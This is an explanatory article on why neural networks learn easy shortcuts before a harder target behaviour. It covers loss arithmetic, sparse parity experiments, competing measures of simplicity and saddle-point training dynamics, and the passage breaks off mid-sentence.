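# Why models learn a target behaviour only after easier ways of reducing loss are exhausted

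## What does it mean to learn the easiest solution first?

Neural networks usually learn the simple patterns in their training data before the complicated ones, and sometimes they learn only the simple ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It matters because people generally train a network to get one particular ability, the target behaviour, but there is nearly always an easier way to get most of the training examples right. The network may then learn the target behaviour late, or not at all.

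### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network produces answers to a batch of examples, and a formula computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers were. Calculus then gives the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. Each move is a training step. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let other people later test what a model could do at step 2,000 that it could not do at step 1,000.

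Gradient descent uses only information about how small changes to the current weights affect the loss. It therefore keeps building a solution that already lowers the loss when half-built, but gets very little guidance toward one that lowers the loss only once all its parts are in place, however good the finished solution would be. "Easier" here means "found sooner in training". Formal measures instead try to predict ease from the task itself.

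Some easier solutions are harmless. Others are shortcuts, which work on most training examples but give wrong answers in some cases where the target behaviour would be right. The review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but has learned to detect grass, so it fails on a cow at the beach. The beach photograph is a conflict example because the shortcut and the target behaviour give different answers on it.

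### A worked example

In a task with yes/no answers, half of them yes, the network outputs a probability for each answer. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The loss on an example is zero when that probability is 100%. A network that cannot tell which answer is correct minimizes its average loss by giving each answer a probability of 50%, which results in a loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 on every example.

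Now suppose the data contain a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. A network that relies only on this shortcut minimises its average loss by assigning 90% probability to the shortcut's answer. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 on the nine examples in ten where the shortcut is right, and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 on the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. (At 99% confidence the average would be 0.470, because each mistake would add much more loss.) The shortcut has removed 0.368 out of 0.693, about 53% of the possible reduction. It can't remove the remaining 0.325, so the network needs the target behaviour to do that.

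| What the network has learned | Loss | Accuracy on all examples | Accuracy on conflict examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| The shortcut | 0.325 | 90% | 0% |
| The target behaviour | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The shortcut looks better by accuracy than by loss, because it gets 90% of examples right but leaves almost half of the loss in place. Conflict examples make up a tenth of the data but account for about 71% of that remaining loss. The shortcut does worse than guessing on them, so accuracy on conflict examples is a sensitive measure of what a network has learned.

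If the model learns the target behaviour early, the loss falls from 0.693 to near zero without stopping at 0.325, and accuracy on conflict examples rises from 50% to 100%, perhaps after a brief dip. If the model learns it late, the loss drops quickly to about 0.325 and then hardly moves for a while (a plateau). Accuracy on conflict examples meanwhile falls from 50% to nearly zero, and it rises to 100% only when the loss falls again. If the model never learns the target behaviour, the loss stays near 0.325 and accuracy on conflict examples stays near zero.

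Someone who stops the run on the plateau, before that second fall, cannot tell from these two curves whether the model would have learned the behaviour later or not at all.

The arithmetic assumes that the network is trained on new examples throughout. On a small fixed training set, a large network can also reduce the loss to zero by memorising each conflict example individually, so accuracy has to be measured on conflict examples outside the training set.

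### What the outcomes look like in real runs

Sparse parity is a good laboratory version of a hard target. The input is a string of bits, and the network has to say whether the number of ones in a few particular positions is odd, without being told which positions. Suppose the positions are the first, fourth and seventh. A learner that has worked out the first and fourth still gets only half the answers right, because the seventh bit flips the answer half the time. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on such tasks, for instance with 50 bits and three hidden positions. For nearly all the networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a version with 40 bits.

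Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used two parities to build a task very close to the worked example. The target was a parity of ten positions, and the shortcut was a parity of four other positions that agreed with the target 90% of the time. A two-layer network trained with cross-entropy learned the target only after it had come to follow the shortcut completely, which is the "late" outcome. The network eventually fitted the target perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. The shortcut did not come first when Qiu and colleagues replaced the parities with functions that a network can learn piece by piece. The network then learned the target and the shortcut over the same period.

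Sometimes a model never learns the target behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the corners, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere. Position and shape never conflicted in the training set, so the network could use this shortcut to remove all of the loss without learning shape. A model can also fail to learn the target behaviour when doing so would reduce the loss further. Qiu and colleagues suggest on theoretical grounds that this can happen in small networks, because the neurons that have learned the shortcut remain in use for it. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a related failure in language models. The longer he withheld the data for a skill, the longer the model took to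 learn it afterwards. When he withheld the data past a certain step, the model never learned the skill, although the loss on held-out text kept falling smoothly.

Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word or part of a word. They are trained to predict the next token, and the loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed one skill through the training of Pythia, a family of models with 154 public checkpoints each. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". The version with 160 million weights began near chance (50%) when choosing between the two names, fell to 31.7% correct at step 2,000, and later rose to near-perfect accuracy. Nine further runs of the same size also dipped below chance.

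Components that copy the repeated name partly caused the dip. Copying a recent name is presumably a decent rule for text in general, which would make these sentences its conflict examples. The model's overall loss still fell without a plateau, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, because such sentences are a tiny part of all text. In a language model, then, the dip and recovery may be visible only to someone who tests for that one skill.

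### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the idea dates from 2017 to 2020. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on noise. They trained each network for one pass through the data and repeated this from 100 random starting points. The networks classified some real images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When noise replaced the images, how often each example was classified correctly varied about as much as it would by chance. The networks evidently learned patterns that many images share first, and memorised individual cases later.

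In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) gave "simple" a more precise meaning for yes/no tasks by using a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. On one task made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, such a classifier could account for 80% of a network's early success. A control classifier that was equally informative about the labels, but otherwise random, accounted for 31%. The network also kept the linear part of what it had learned early on as it learned more.

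*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks go through an even earlier stage, in which they ignore the input and settle on the best constant answer. If 70% of the answers were yes, giving yes a 70% probability every time would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.611. Human volunteers who trained on the same kind of task over three days started the same way.

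In a 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues grouped many known failures under the name shortcut learning, from the cows to a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. They also blamed the loss function, arguing that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. The worked example suggests that this claim is too general, since a shortcut that is right 90% of the time still leaves 0.325 of loss to remove. The claim fits best where the shortcut is almost perfect.

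In the same year, Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applied the idea to language models. It measures loss in bits per character (one bit is 0.693 in the units above, the loss from guessing a coin toss). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces this to around 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. Later gains are tiny, with always matching "she" to a woman's name reducing loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. The essay calls neural nets "lazy", and the abilities people care about most account for only the last small reductions in loss.

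That was a sketch with rough numbers, not an experiment, but published findings support its early part. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes findings that models' predictions first track the frequency of single words, then of pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five. Learning doesn't have to come in steps, though. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes plateaus and sudden drops in loss in many types of network, but notes that the same networks can learn smoothly if their weights start from different values.

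### Four claims that are easy to confuse

All of this work concerns the order in which networks learn things, but it doesn't settle why the harder skill comes later. "Networks learn the easiest solution first" can mean at least four different things.

The target behaviour may simply take longer to learn than the easier skill, say 50,000 steps. In that case, both begin to develop at the first step, and neither affects the other.

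Alternatively, the harder skill may compete with the easier solution for each update. Each training step moves the weights in a single direction, averaged over the whole batch. While the easier solution supplies most of the gradient, it largely determines that direction, and the harder skill improves little or even gets worse. This competition should end once the network has learned the easier solution.

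Suppression of the signal is different because it continues after the network has learned the easier solution. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from each example is proportional to the probability the network puts on the wrong answer. A network that guesses puts 0.5 on the wrong answer for every example. A network that uses the 90% shortcut puts 0.1 on it for nine-tenths of the examples and 0.9 for the rest, an average of 0.18. The gradient towards the target behaviour is therefore 36% of what it would be if the network were guessing. Qiu and colleagues derive the same factor as 4λ(1−λ), where λ is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. At 99%, the factor is below 4%. This effect is usually called gradient starvation.

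Finally, the harder skill may need the easier one as a component. The piece-by-piece functions in *Complexity Matters*, known as staircase functions, are an example. They have the form x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so a network that has found one term needs only one more variable to reach the next. A parity has no simpler terms to learn first, and the time to learn it grows exponentially with the number of bits involved, while the time for a staircase grows only polynomially. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* argues that some abilities of language models also depend on earlier ones. Learning abilities in a regular order would not be enough to prove this, since skills that are merely slower to learn would also arrive in a regular order.

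Removing the easier solution from the data distinguishes these claims. The model then learns the harder skill at the same step as before if that skill is only slower to learn, sooner if the easier solution was competing with it or suppressing it, and later or never if it needed the easier skill as a component. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the target took longer to learn when the shortcut was present, and much longer once the shortcut's reliability passed a threshold, so slowness alone cannot fully explain those results. Several of the claims can hold in one run, but they call for opposite remedies. Deleting the easy examples helps if they suppress the target behaviour but does harm if the target behaviour builds on them. Each experiment should therefore be treated as evidence for the particular claim it tests.

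## What makes one solution easier to learn than another?

A measure of ease has to predict, before training, which solution the network will find first. Otherwise, "networks learn the easiest solution first" is true by definition. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen measures, and people tend to use the word "simple" for all of them.

### Low frequencies first

Almost any curve can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves. Networks usually fit the slow waves first, a tendency called spectral bias. For example, a network learning sin(x) + sin(10x) will typically fit sin(x) before sin(10x). A network learning to reproduce a photograph starts with a blur and fills in the detail later. Theorists have proved versions of this for networks in general, but the proofs are too coarse to distinguish between architectures.

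For bit strings, the counterpart of frequency is the number of bits multiplied together. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, a parity of ten bits is a single product of ten terms, so its frequency is 10. A ten-step staircase function ends in the same product, so its highest frequency is also 10. But the staircase is far easier to learn because it includes easier terms that a model can learn first, a difference that the highest frequency doesn't measure.

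In image tasks, the frequency of patterns in the image is also distinct from the frequency of the function that the model learns. For example, a classifier that detects fine stripes by adding up weighted pixel values responds to high-frequency patterns in the image, but it is a linear function of the pixels, so its own frequency is about as low as possible.

*Position* (2026) distinguishes spectral bias from a bias towards simple statistics of the data. Under the second bias, networks first learn differences between the average examples of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later relationships among three or more values. *Position* also raises the possibility that both biases arise because networks just learn whatever occurs most often in the data, and low-frequency patterns and simple statistics may happen to be common in nature.

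### Few units, few inputs, low sensitivity

Another approach is to count the parts a solution needs. Zhang and colleagues count hidden units in an ordinary network, kernels (small filters that slide across an image) in a convolutional network, and attention heads (which carry information from one token to another) in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In their theory, training adds these parts one at a time.

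In practice, sparse parities are much harder to learn than sparse majorities, as *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) confirms, even though with three bits the two can be represented with almost the same number of hidden units. The most common kind of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit can add one bend to a graph. As the number of ones among the three bits goes from 0 to 3, the parity goes 0, 1, 0, 1, which three units can produce. The majority vote goes 0, 0, 1, 1, which takes two.

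Sensitivity distinguishes a three-bit parity from a three-way majority, which counting inputs can't do because both rules depend on three. A rule's sensitivity is the sum, over its input bits, of the probability that flipping that bit changes the answer. Flipping any bit of a parity always changes the answer, so the parity's sensitivity is 3. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time, so the majority's sensitivity is 1.5.

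Peters and colleagues tested these ideas by randomly flipping input bits in the training data, without changing the labels, and then testing on clean inputs. Transformers still learned sparse parities and sparse majorities of an odd number of bits. They typically failed to learn random functions of a few inputs, even when their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. So depending on only a few inputs was not enough to make a rule learnable.

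Peters and colleagues argue that noise usually makes the best rule simpler, and that the transformer's own bias toward low sensitivity then keeps it at that simpler rule. For example, suppose the true rule is "answer yes only if all three bits are 1", and noise flips each bit a quarter of the time. When the network sees three ones, the chance that none was flipped is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is "no" even then. The most accurate rule on the noisy data is therefore to answer "no" to everything, which has a sensitivity of zero, against 0.75 for the true rule. Parities and majorities over an odd number of bits are unusual because the same rule is best with or without noise.

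### Description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule and then pays extra for every label the rule predicts badly:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + cost of describing the labels given the rule

The length of each encoded label is its cross-entropy loss in bits. The rule has to be described only once, but the total length of the encoded labels grows with the number of examples N.

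The 90% shortcut from the worked example has a loss of 0.325 nats, or 0.469 bits, per example. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe, and the target behaviour, which predicts every label perfectly, takes 500. Guessing needs no description, but each label takes one bit to encode.

| Training examples | Guessing | Shortcut | Target behaviour | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 500 | Guessing |
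| 200 | 200 | 114 | 500 | Shortcut |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 500 | Shortcut |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 958 | 500 | Target behaviour |

The target behaviour requires the fewest bits in total once there are about 1,024 examples (480 / 0.469). If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, it would require only 0.081 bits per example, and the switch would come at about 5,940 examples.

To test this on networks, Marty and colleagues built a task from handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. The digit's colour was a shortcut that worked 75% of the time in one set-up, while its shape was always reliable. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on shape.

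In another set-up, more data eventually did harm. Shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time, and colour indicated opposite labels in two halves of the data. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which half an image came from, but the network had to memorise 100 such patterns to use this information. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, and then the networks switched to using the patterns. Across many variants, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

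The result is strong, but the claim it supports is narrower than it might seem. Nobody can compute the true length of a rule inside a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated it. They trained networks on data where only one feature was informative and added up the extra loss on unseen examples until the network had learned that feature. A "short" rule is thus one that a network learns from few examples. The account uses measurements of each feature alone to predict which one wins when several are present, but it doesn't explain why networks need fewer examples to learn colour than shape. The account also concerns the size of the training set. Each network trained until it stopped improving, so the experiment doesn't show what a single network learns first.

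### The low-hanging fruit prior

Description length judges a solution as a whole, but gradient descent never sees the whole. The low-hanging fruit prior is the idea that training favours solutions it can assemble from separately useful pieces, even if a more compact solution exists. (A prior is a preference among solutions that exists before any data come in.)

The standard illustration compares two 10-parameter circuits, each useful alone, with one indivisible 15-parameter circuit that reaches the same loss as the pair. Suppose that each parameter has two possible settings and that training guesses at random. Finding the 15-parameter circuit means searching 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Each smaller circuit has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and because the first lowers the loss by itself, training can keep it while searching for the second. Finding the pair therefore means searching 2,048 combinations,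 a sixteenth as many, even though the pair is less simple, with a third more parameters. If neither small circuit helped without the other, training would have to search 2²⁰ combinations, over a million.

The argument predicts the gap between staircases and parities, even though gradient descent does not guess at random and the people who proposed the argument say parameter counts are a crude guide to how hard even one circuit is to find.

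Its proponents also ran an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They combined each digit with a 4×4 pattern that carried the same label, so a network could classify the image by reading the digit or by memorising the patterns. They designed the two tasks to be about equally complex, and the network learned both at comparable rates. When the researchers moved the weights in a direction that disabled one solution and preserved the other, the loss rose about a tenth as much as it did for the disabled solution alone, so both solutions were evidently helping to reduce the loss.

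This supports the prior in one respect, because the network kept learning useful pieces when one complete solution would have been enough. It is also evidence against the idea that networks always learn one thing at a time. So is a companion experiment on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), where circuits formed in sequence but often two or three at a time. But the MNIST result depends on the two tasks being equally hard, and nearly every measure of ease would predict similar rates in that case.

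The outcome is very different when the tasks are unequal. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who paired each MNIST digit with a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half of the image was enough to give the right answer. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to their predictions. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not change this.

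### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. For example, a photograph of a truck is less available than an image of the digit 1, even if both predict the label perfectly.

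One study generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, and turned each into a pattern across 100 input values. Multiplying a pattern by a constant made that feature more available without making it more informative. In one test, the intended feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's pattern was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

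In their theory of very wide two-layer ReLU networks, the network relies more on the feature with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the strength of the pattern and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie on that feature. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this rule, the network relies more on the less accurate feature once its pattern is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The theory uses several approximations, so the exact figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a real disadvantage in accuracy.

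In images, availability can depend on size. An image classifier relied more on a less predictive object than on a more predictive one when the less predictive object took up four times as much of the picture. In bird photographs, where the background was the shortcut, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on examples in which the bird and background conflicted.

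Outside such controlled data, availability is hard to measure without watching what the network learns. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic data based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much training on one example changes the network's output on another. The network fits label patterns fastest when they align with the kernel's strongest directions. The measure is therefore close to a direct calculation of learning speed, at least while the kernel stays roughly constant.

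### The network matters too

All of these measures are less useful because what is easy to learn depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, on parities that covered half the bits of a string. The paper varied a feature's availability by changing the length of its string, and its predictivity by adding noise. The transformer handled noise better, while the MLP handled long strings better. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters reliably learned strings of 18 bits from a continuous supply of new examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 had trouble learning strings of 8.

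More data did not always help the transformer. After 10,000 training steps on 18-bit strings, it reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 training examples but only 50% with 80,000, when it hadn't learned even the training set. This seems to contradict what Marty and colleagues found, but their networks trained until they stopped improving. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit task perfectly from 80,000 examples. More data can make a complex rule worth learning, but the model may need more training steps to learn it.

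Paren also gave the networks five weak features, each right 60% of the time, alongside a more complex feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer generally failed to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits long. A continuous supply of new examples helped the MLP but often made the transformer worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because at equal width settings the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two used different learning rates and regularisation.

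The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter as much. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained the same image network from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the starting size, although every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, it varied by 4.3 points. Whether a network keeps any preference for simple functions it had before training may therefore depend on how it is trained.

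A stronger simplicity bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the bias in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured the bias by how strongly the models responded to coarse rather than fine image content, so "frequency" in their paper describes the image rather than the function the model learns. Strengthening the bias in one model raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions from 90.7% to 92.1%. The same change cut its accuracy from 41% to 27% on images that an attacker had subtly altered using the model's own gradients. On wildlife photographs, which contain more fine detail, the best setting was closer to the original, and one transformer did better with a weaker bias.

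### Where the measures disagree

Paren expects the measures to be highly correlated in practice, since all of them reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. Das and colleagues, however, call several of them "inequivalent", and it's easy to find two rules that different measures rank in opposite orders. For example, if the input is 41 random bits, one rule could be the majority vote of all 41 and the other the parity of three of them.

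| Measure | Majority of 41 bits | Parity of 3 bits | Easier by this measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Mostly single bits | Product of three bits | Majority |
| ReLU units needed | 2 | 3 | Majority, narrowly |
| Inputs used | 41 | 3 | Parity |
| Sensitivity | 5.1 | 3 | Parity |
| Bits needed to say which inputs matter | 0 | 13.4 | Majority |
| Accuracy using one bit alone | 56% | 50% | Majority |

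A network would almost certainly learn the majority first. It is a linear rule, the kind that Nakkiran and colleagues found networks learn early. Every bit also gives a little information about the majority from the first training step, whereas no single bit gives any information about the parity. Sensitivity correctly separated the three-bit majority from the three-bit parity, but it ranks this pair in the wrong order.

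## Does the harder skill wait for the easier one, or is it only slower?

Knowing which of two skills is easier lets us predict which one a network learns first, but not whether it would have learned the harder one sooner if the easier one had been absent. That depends on the structure of the task and, more than one might expect, on the optimiser.

### Slower, but not waiting

The simplest network that learns in stages is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another, so it can only compute linear functions. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how such a network trains.

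They split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns. Each pattern has a strength s, which measures how closely one combination of inputs goes with one combination of outputs. In the simplest case, the network represents a pattern with a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second, so the amount it has learned is the product u = ab. It has learned the whole pattern when u = s. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the two weights at these rates:

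da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so both grow very slowly while they are tiny. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is logistic growth, which is exponential at first and levels off at s. To find how long it takes, rearrange the equation and integrate from the starting value u₀:

t = [ln(u/(s − u)) − ln(u₀/(s − u₀))] / (2s)

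At the halfway point, u = s/2, the first logarithm is zero. The time to learn half the pattern is therefore

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / (2s)

Suppose the data contain a strong pattern with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, and both start from u₀ = 0.001. The network learns half of the strong pattern by time ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 and half of the weak one by time ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned | Loss |
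| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 3.99 |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.00 |

The weak pattern has already grown about fifty-fold by time 2, from 0.001 to 0.052, but it is still too small to affect the loss much, so it can look as if learning only starts then. Its equation has no term for the strong pattern, so if we deleted the strong pattern from the data, the network would still reach the halfway point of the weak one at time 3.45.

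The patterns are fully independent only for specially chosen starting weights. With random starting weights, the equations have extra terms that make patterns compete for the same hidden units. When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random weights, this competition delayed learning somewhat, but the formula was still a reasonable approximation. The formula also roughly fitted a nonlinear network on the same task, although they expected the fit to depend on the task.

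Computing each gradient from a random batch of examples adds noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that this noise makes each pattern take longer to learn but doesn't change the order in which the network learns them.

### Why learning comes in stages

Zhang and colleagues extend this account to other architectures. Their theory is based on saddle points, settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to lower loss. The loss plateaus because gradient descent slows near a saddle point, then falls faster as gradient descent moves away.

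The saddle points correspond to the best solutions of smaller networks. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, and we add a second unit whose weights are all zero. The output doesn't change, so the original unit's gradient stays zero. The new unit's gradient is also zero, because changing its incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero, and vice versa. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a resting point in the two-unit network. It is usually a saddle point, because giving the second unit non-zero weights could reduce the loss. The same construction works at every width, so a wide network has resting points that correspond to the best solutions with one unit, two units, three units and so on.

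Paths connect these saddle points. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. Mathematicians call such a set of weight settings an invariant manifold, because training that starts in it never leaves. A network moving along one of these manifolds computes something a narrower network could, until it reaches the next saddle point.

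A real network starts near such a set rather than exactly on it, so the theory has to explain why the extra units or directions stay negligible for so long. Zhang and colleagues find two reasons.

In linear networks, the gap opens between directions, because weights grow exponentially along each pattern at a rate set by the pattern's strength. All the hidden units therefore grow along the strongest pattern first. If the weights start at size ε, by the time those for the strongest pattern (strength s₁) are of order 1, those for the next pattern (strength s₂) have reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). In the example above, ε is the square root of 0.001, or about 0.03, and the formula gives 0.1. The product of the weak pattern's weights is then about 0.01, close to the exact value of 0.014 when the strong pattern is half learned.

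In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers, the gap opens between attention heads. Their weights grow faster than exponentially, so a small early lead becomes a large one. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head's weights. Suppose one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. By the time the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one has only reached 0.083, so the lead has grown from 11% to a factor of twelve.

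In simulations, Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together, while adding hidden units to a linear network made little difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, but only shortened them in linear self-attention.

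The theory also predicts smooth learning, mainly when a network starts with large random weights, which put it far from any of the invariant sets. The formula for two patterns shows the trend. Starting from u₀ = 0.1, the halfway times are 0.56 and 1.10, which leaves little room for a plateau between them. Stages also disappear when a single unit can solve the whole task. Networks with tanh units, whose response flattens out for large inputs, probably don't generally learn in stages, even from small weights. Their weights line up in one direction early on, but nothing keeps them lined up.

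Loss can plateau even without small starting weights. In a linear network that starts with large weights confined to a few directions, the loss drops rapidly and then plateaus.

Stages alone are thus weak evidence of waiting. In the two-pattern example, the loss falls in stages even though neither pattern affects the other.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, and results for deeper ones mostly concern the first stage of training. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that the fastest way out of the initial saddle point has a simple form in the later layers, where one direction dominates the weights. The guaranteed dominance grows only with the fourth root of the layer number, so it doubles between layer 1 and layer 16. The early layers can be more complex. It is still a conjecture that later stages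 of training add complexity step by step.

### How long the first plateau lasts

A deep network with tiny weights can spend a long time near its starting point, because the signal shrinks each time it passes through a layer. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long this lasts in networks with smooth activation functions. They gave the first r layers weights of size ε and the remaining layers weights of ordinary size, and found that the time to leave the first plateau depends on ε.

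| Layers with tiny weights | Time grows in proportion to | Effect of reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (constant) | No change |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 1.5 times as long |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 times as long |

The total number of layers changes only the constant factor in the escape time. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear relation between inputs and target, which can be calculated from the training data. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They set the unknown constant from one MNIST measurement and then closely predicted the escape times under other conditions.

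Two of their results limit the idea that networks learn one thing at a time. A network with a single output learns several features of the target together as it leaves the first plateau, in proportions fixed by the data. The formula also applies only if the target has some linear relation to the inputs. A parity of several random bits has none, so a network learning one has to leave the plateau by a slower process that this theory doesn't cover.

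### Competing for the same update

Sometimes the harder skill does wait. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two independent sparse parity tasks, with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare task, not the ten times as long one might expect from its gradient, which was about a tenth as large. Its performance on the rare task began to improve rapidly only after it had finished learning the frequent one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

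Their explanation involves the optimiser. Plain gradient descent adds up the weight changes for the two tasks. Sign descent keeps only the sign of each total, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Adam, which Liu and colleagues used for the parity tasks, behaves partly like sign descent because it rescales the step for each weight.

Suppose a model has four weights. The frequent task calls for changes of +10, +10, −10 and −10, and the rare task for +1, −1, +1 and −1. We can measure progress on the rare task by multiplying each weight's actual change by the change the rare task calls for, then adding up the results.

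| Update | Changes to the four weights | Progress on the rare task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | +11, +9, −9, −11 | 4 |
| Sign descent | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Sign descent, after the network has learned the frequent task | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 4 |

Under plain gradient descent, the rare task contributes to every update in proportion to its gradient. Sign descent makes no progress on the rare task at first, because the frequent task determines the sign of every parameter's update. Once the network has learned the frequent task, the rare task determines every sign, and its small gradient no longer matters because sign descent takes steps of a fixed size. The network can then learn the rare task about as fast as it learned the frequent one, so the total time only doubles.

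Liu and colleagues tested this in a simplified model with 1,000 weights, where each skill is one direction of movement. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare skill grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. With sign descent, that time levelled off as the skill became rarer, at twice the time needed for the frequent skill. Adam fell between the two and didn't show the clear domino effect of sign descent. The parity network did show a domino effect under Adam, so sign-like updates may not fully explain that case. Parity gradients also start small and grow once the network gets close to a solution.

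A second, simpler model treats each update as a limited resource that the skills share. Let rᵢ be the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn, and pᵢ the skill's frequency. Then

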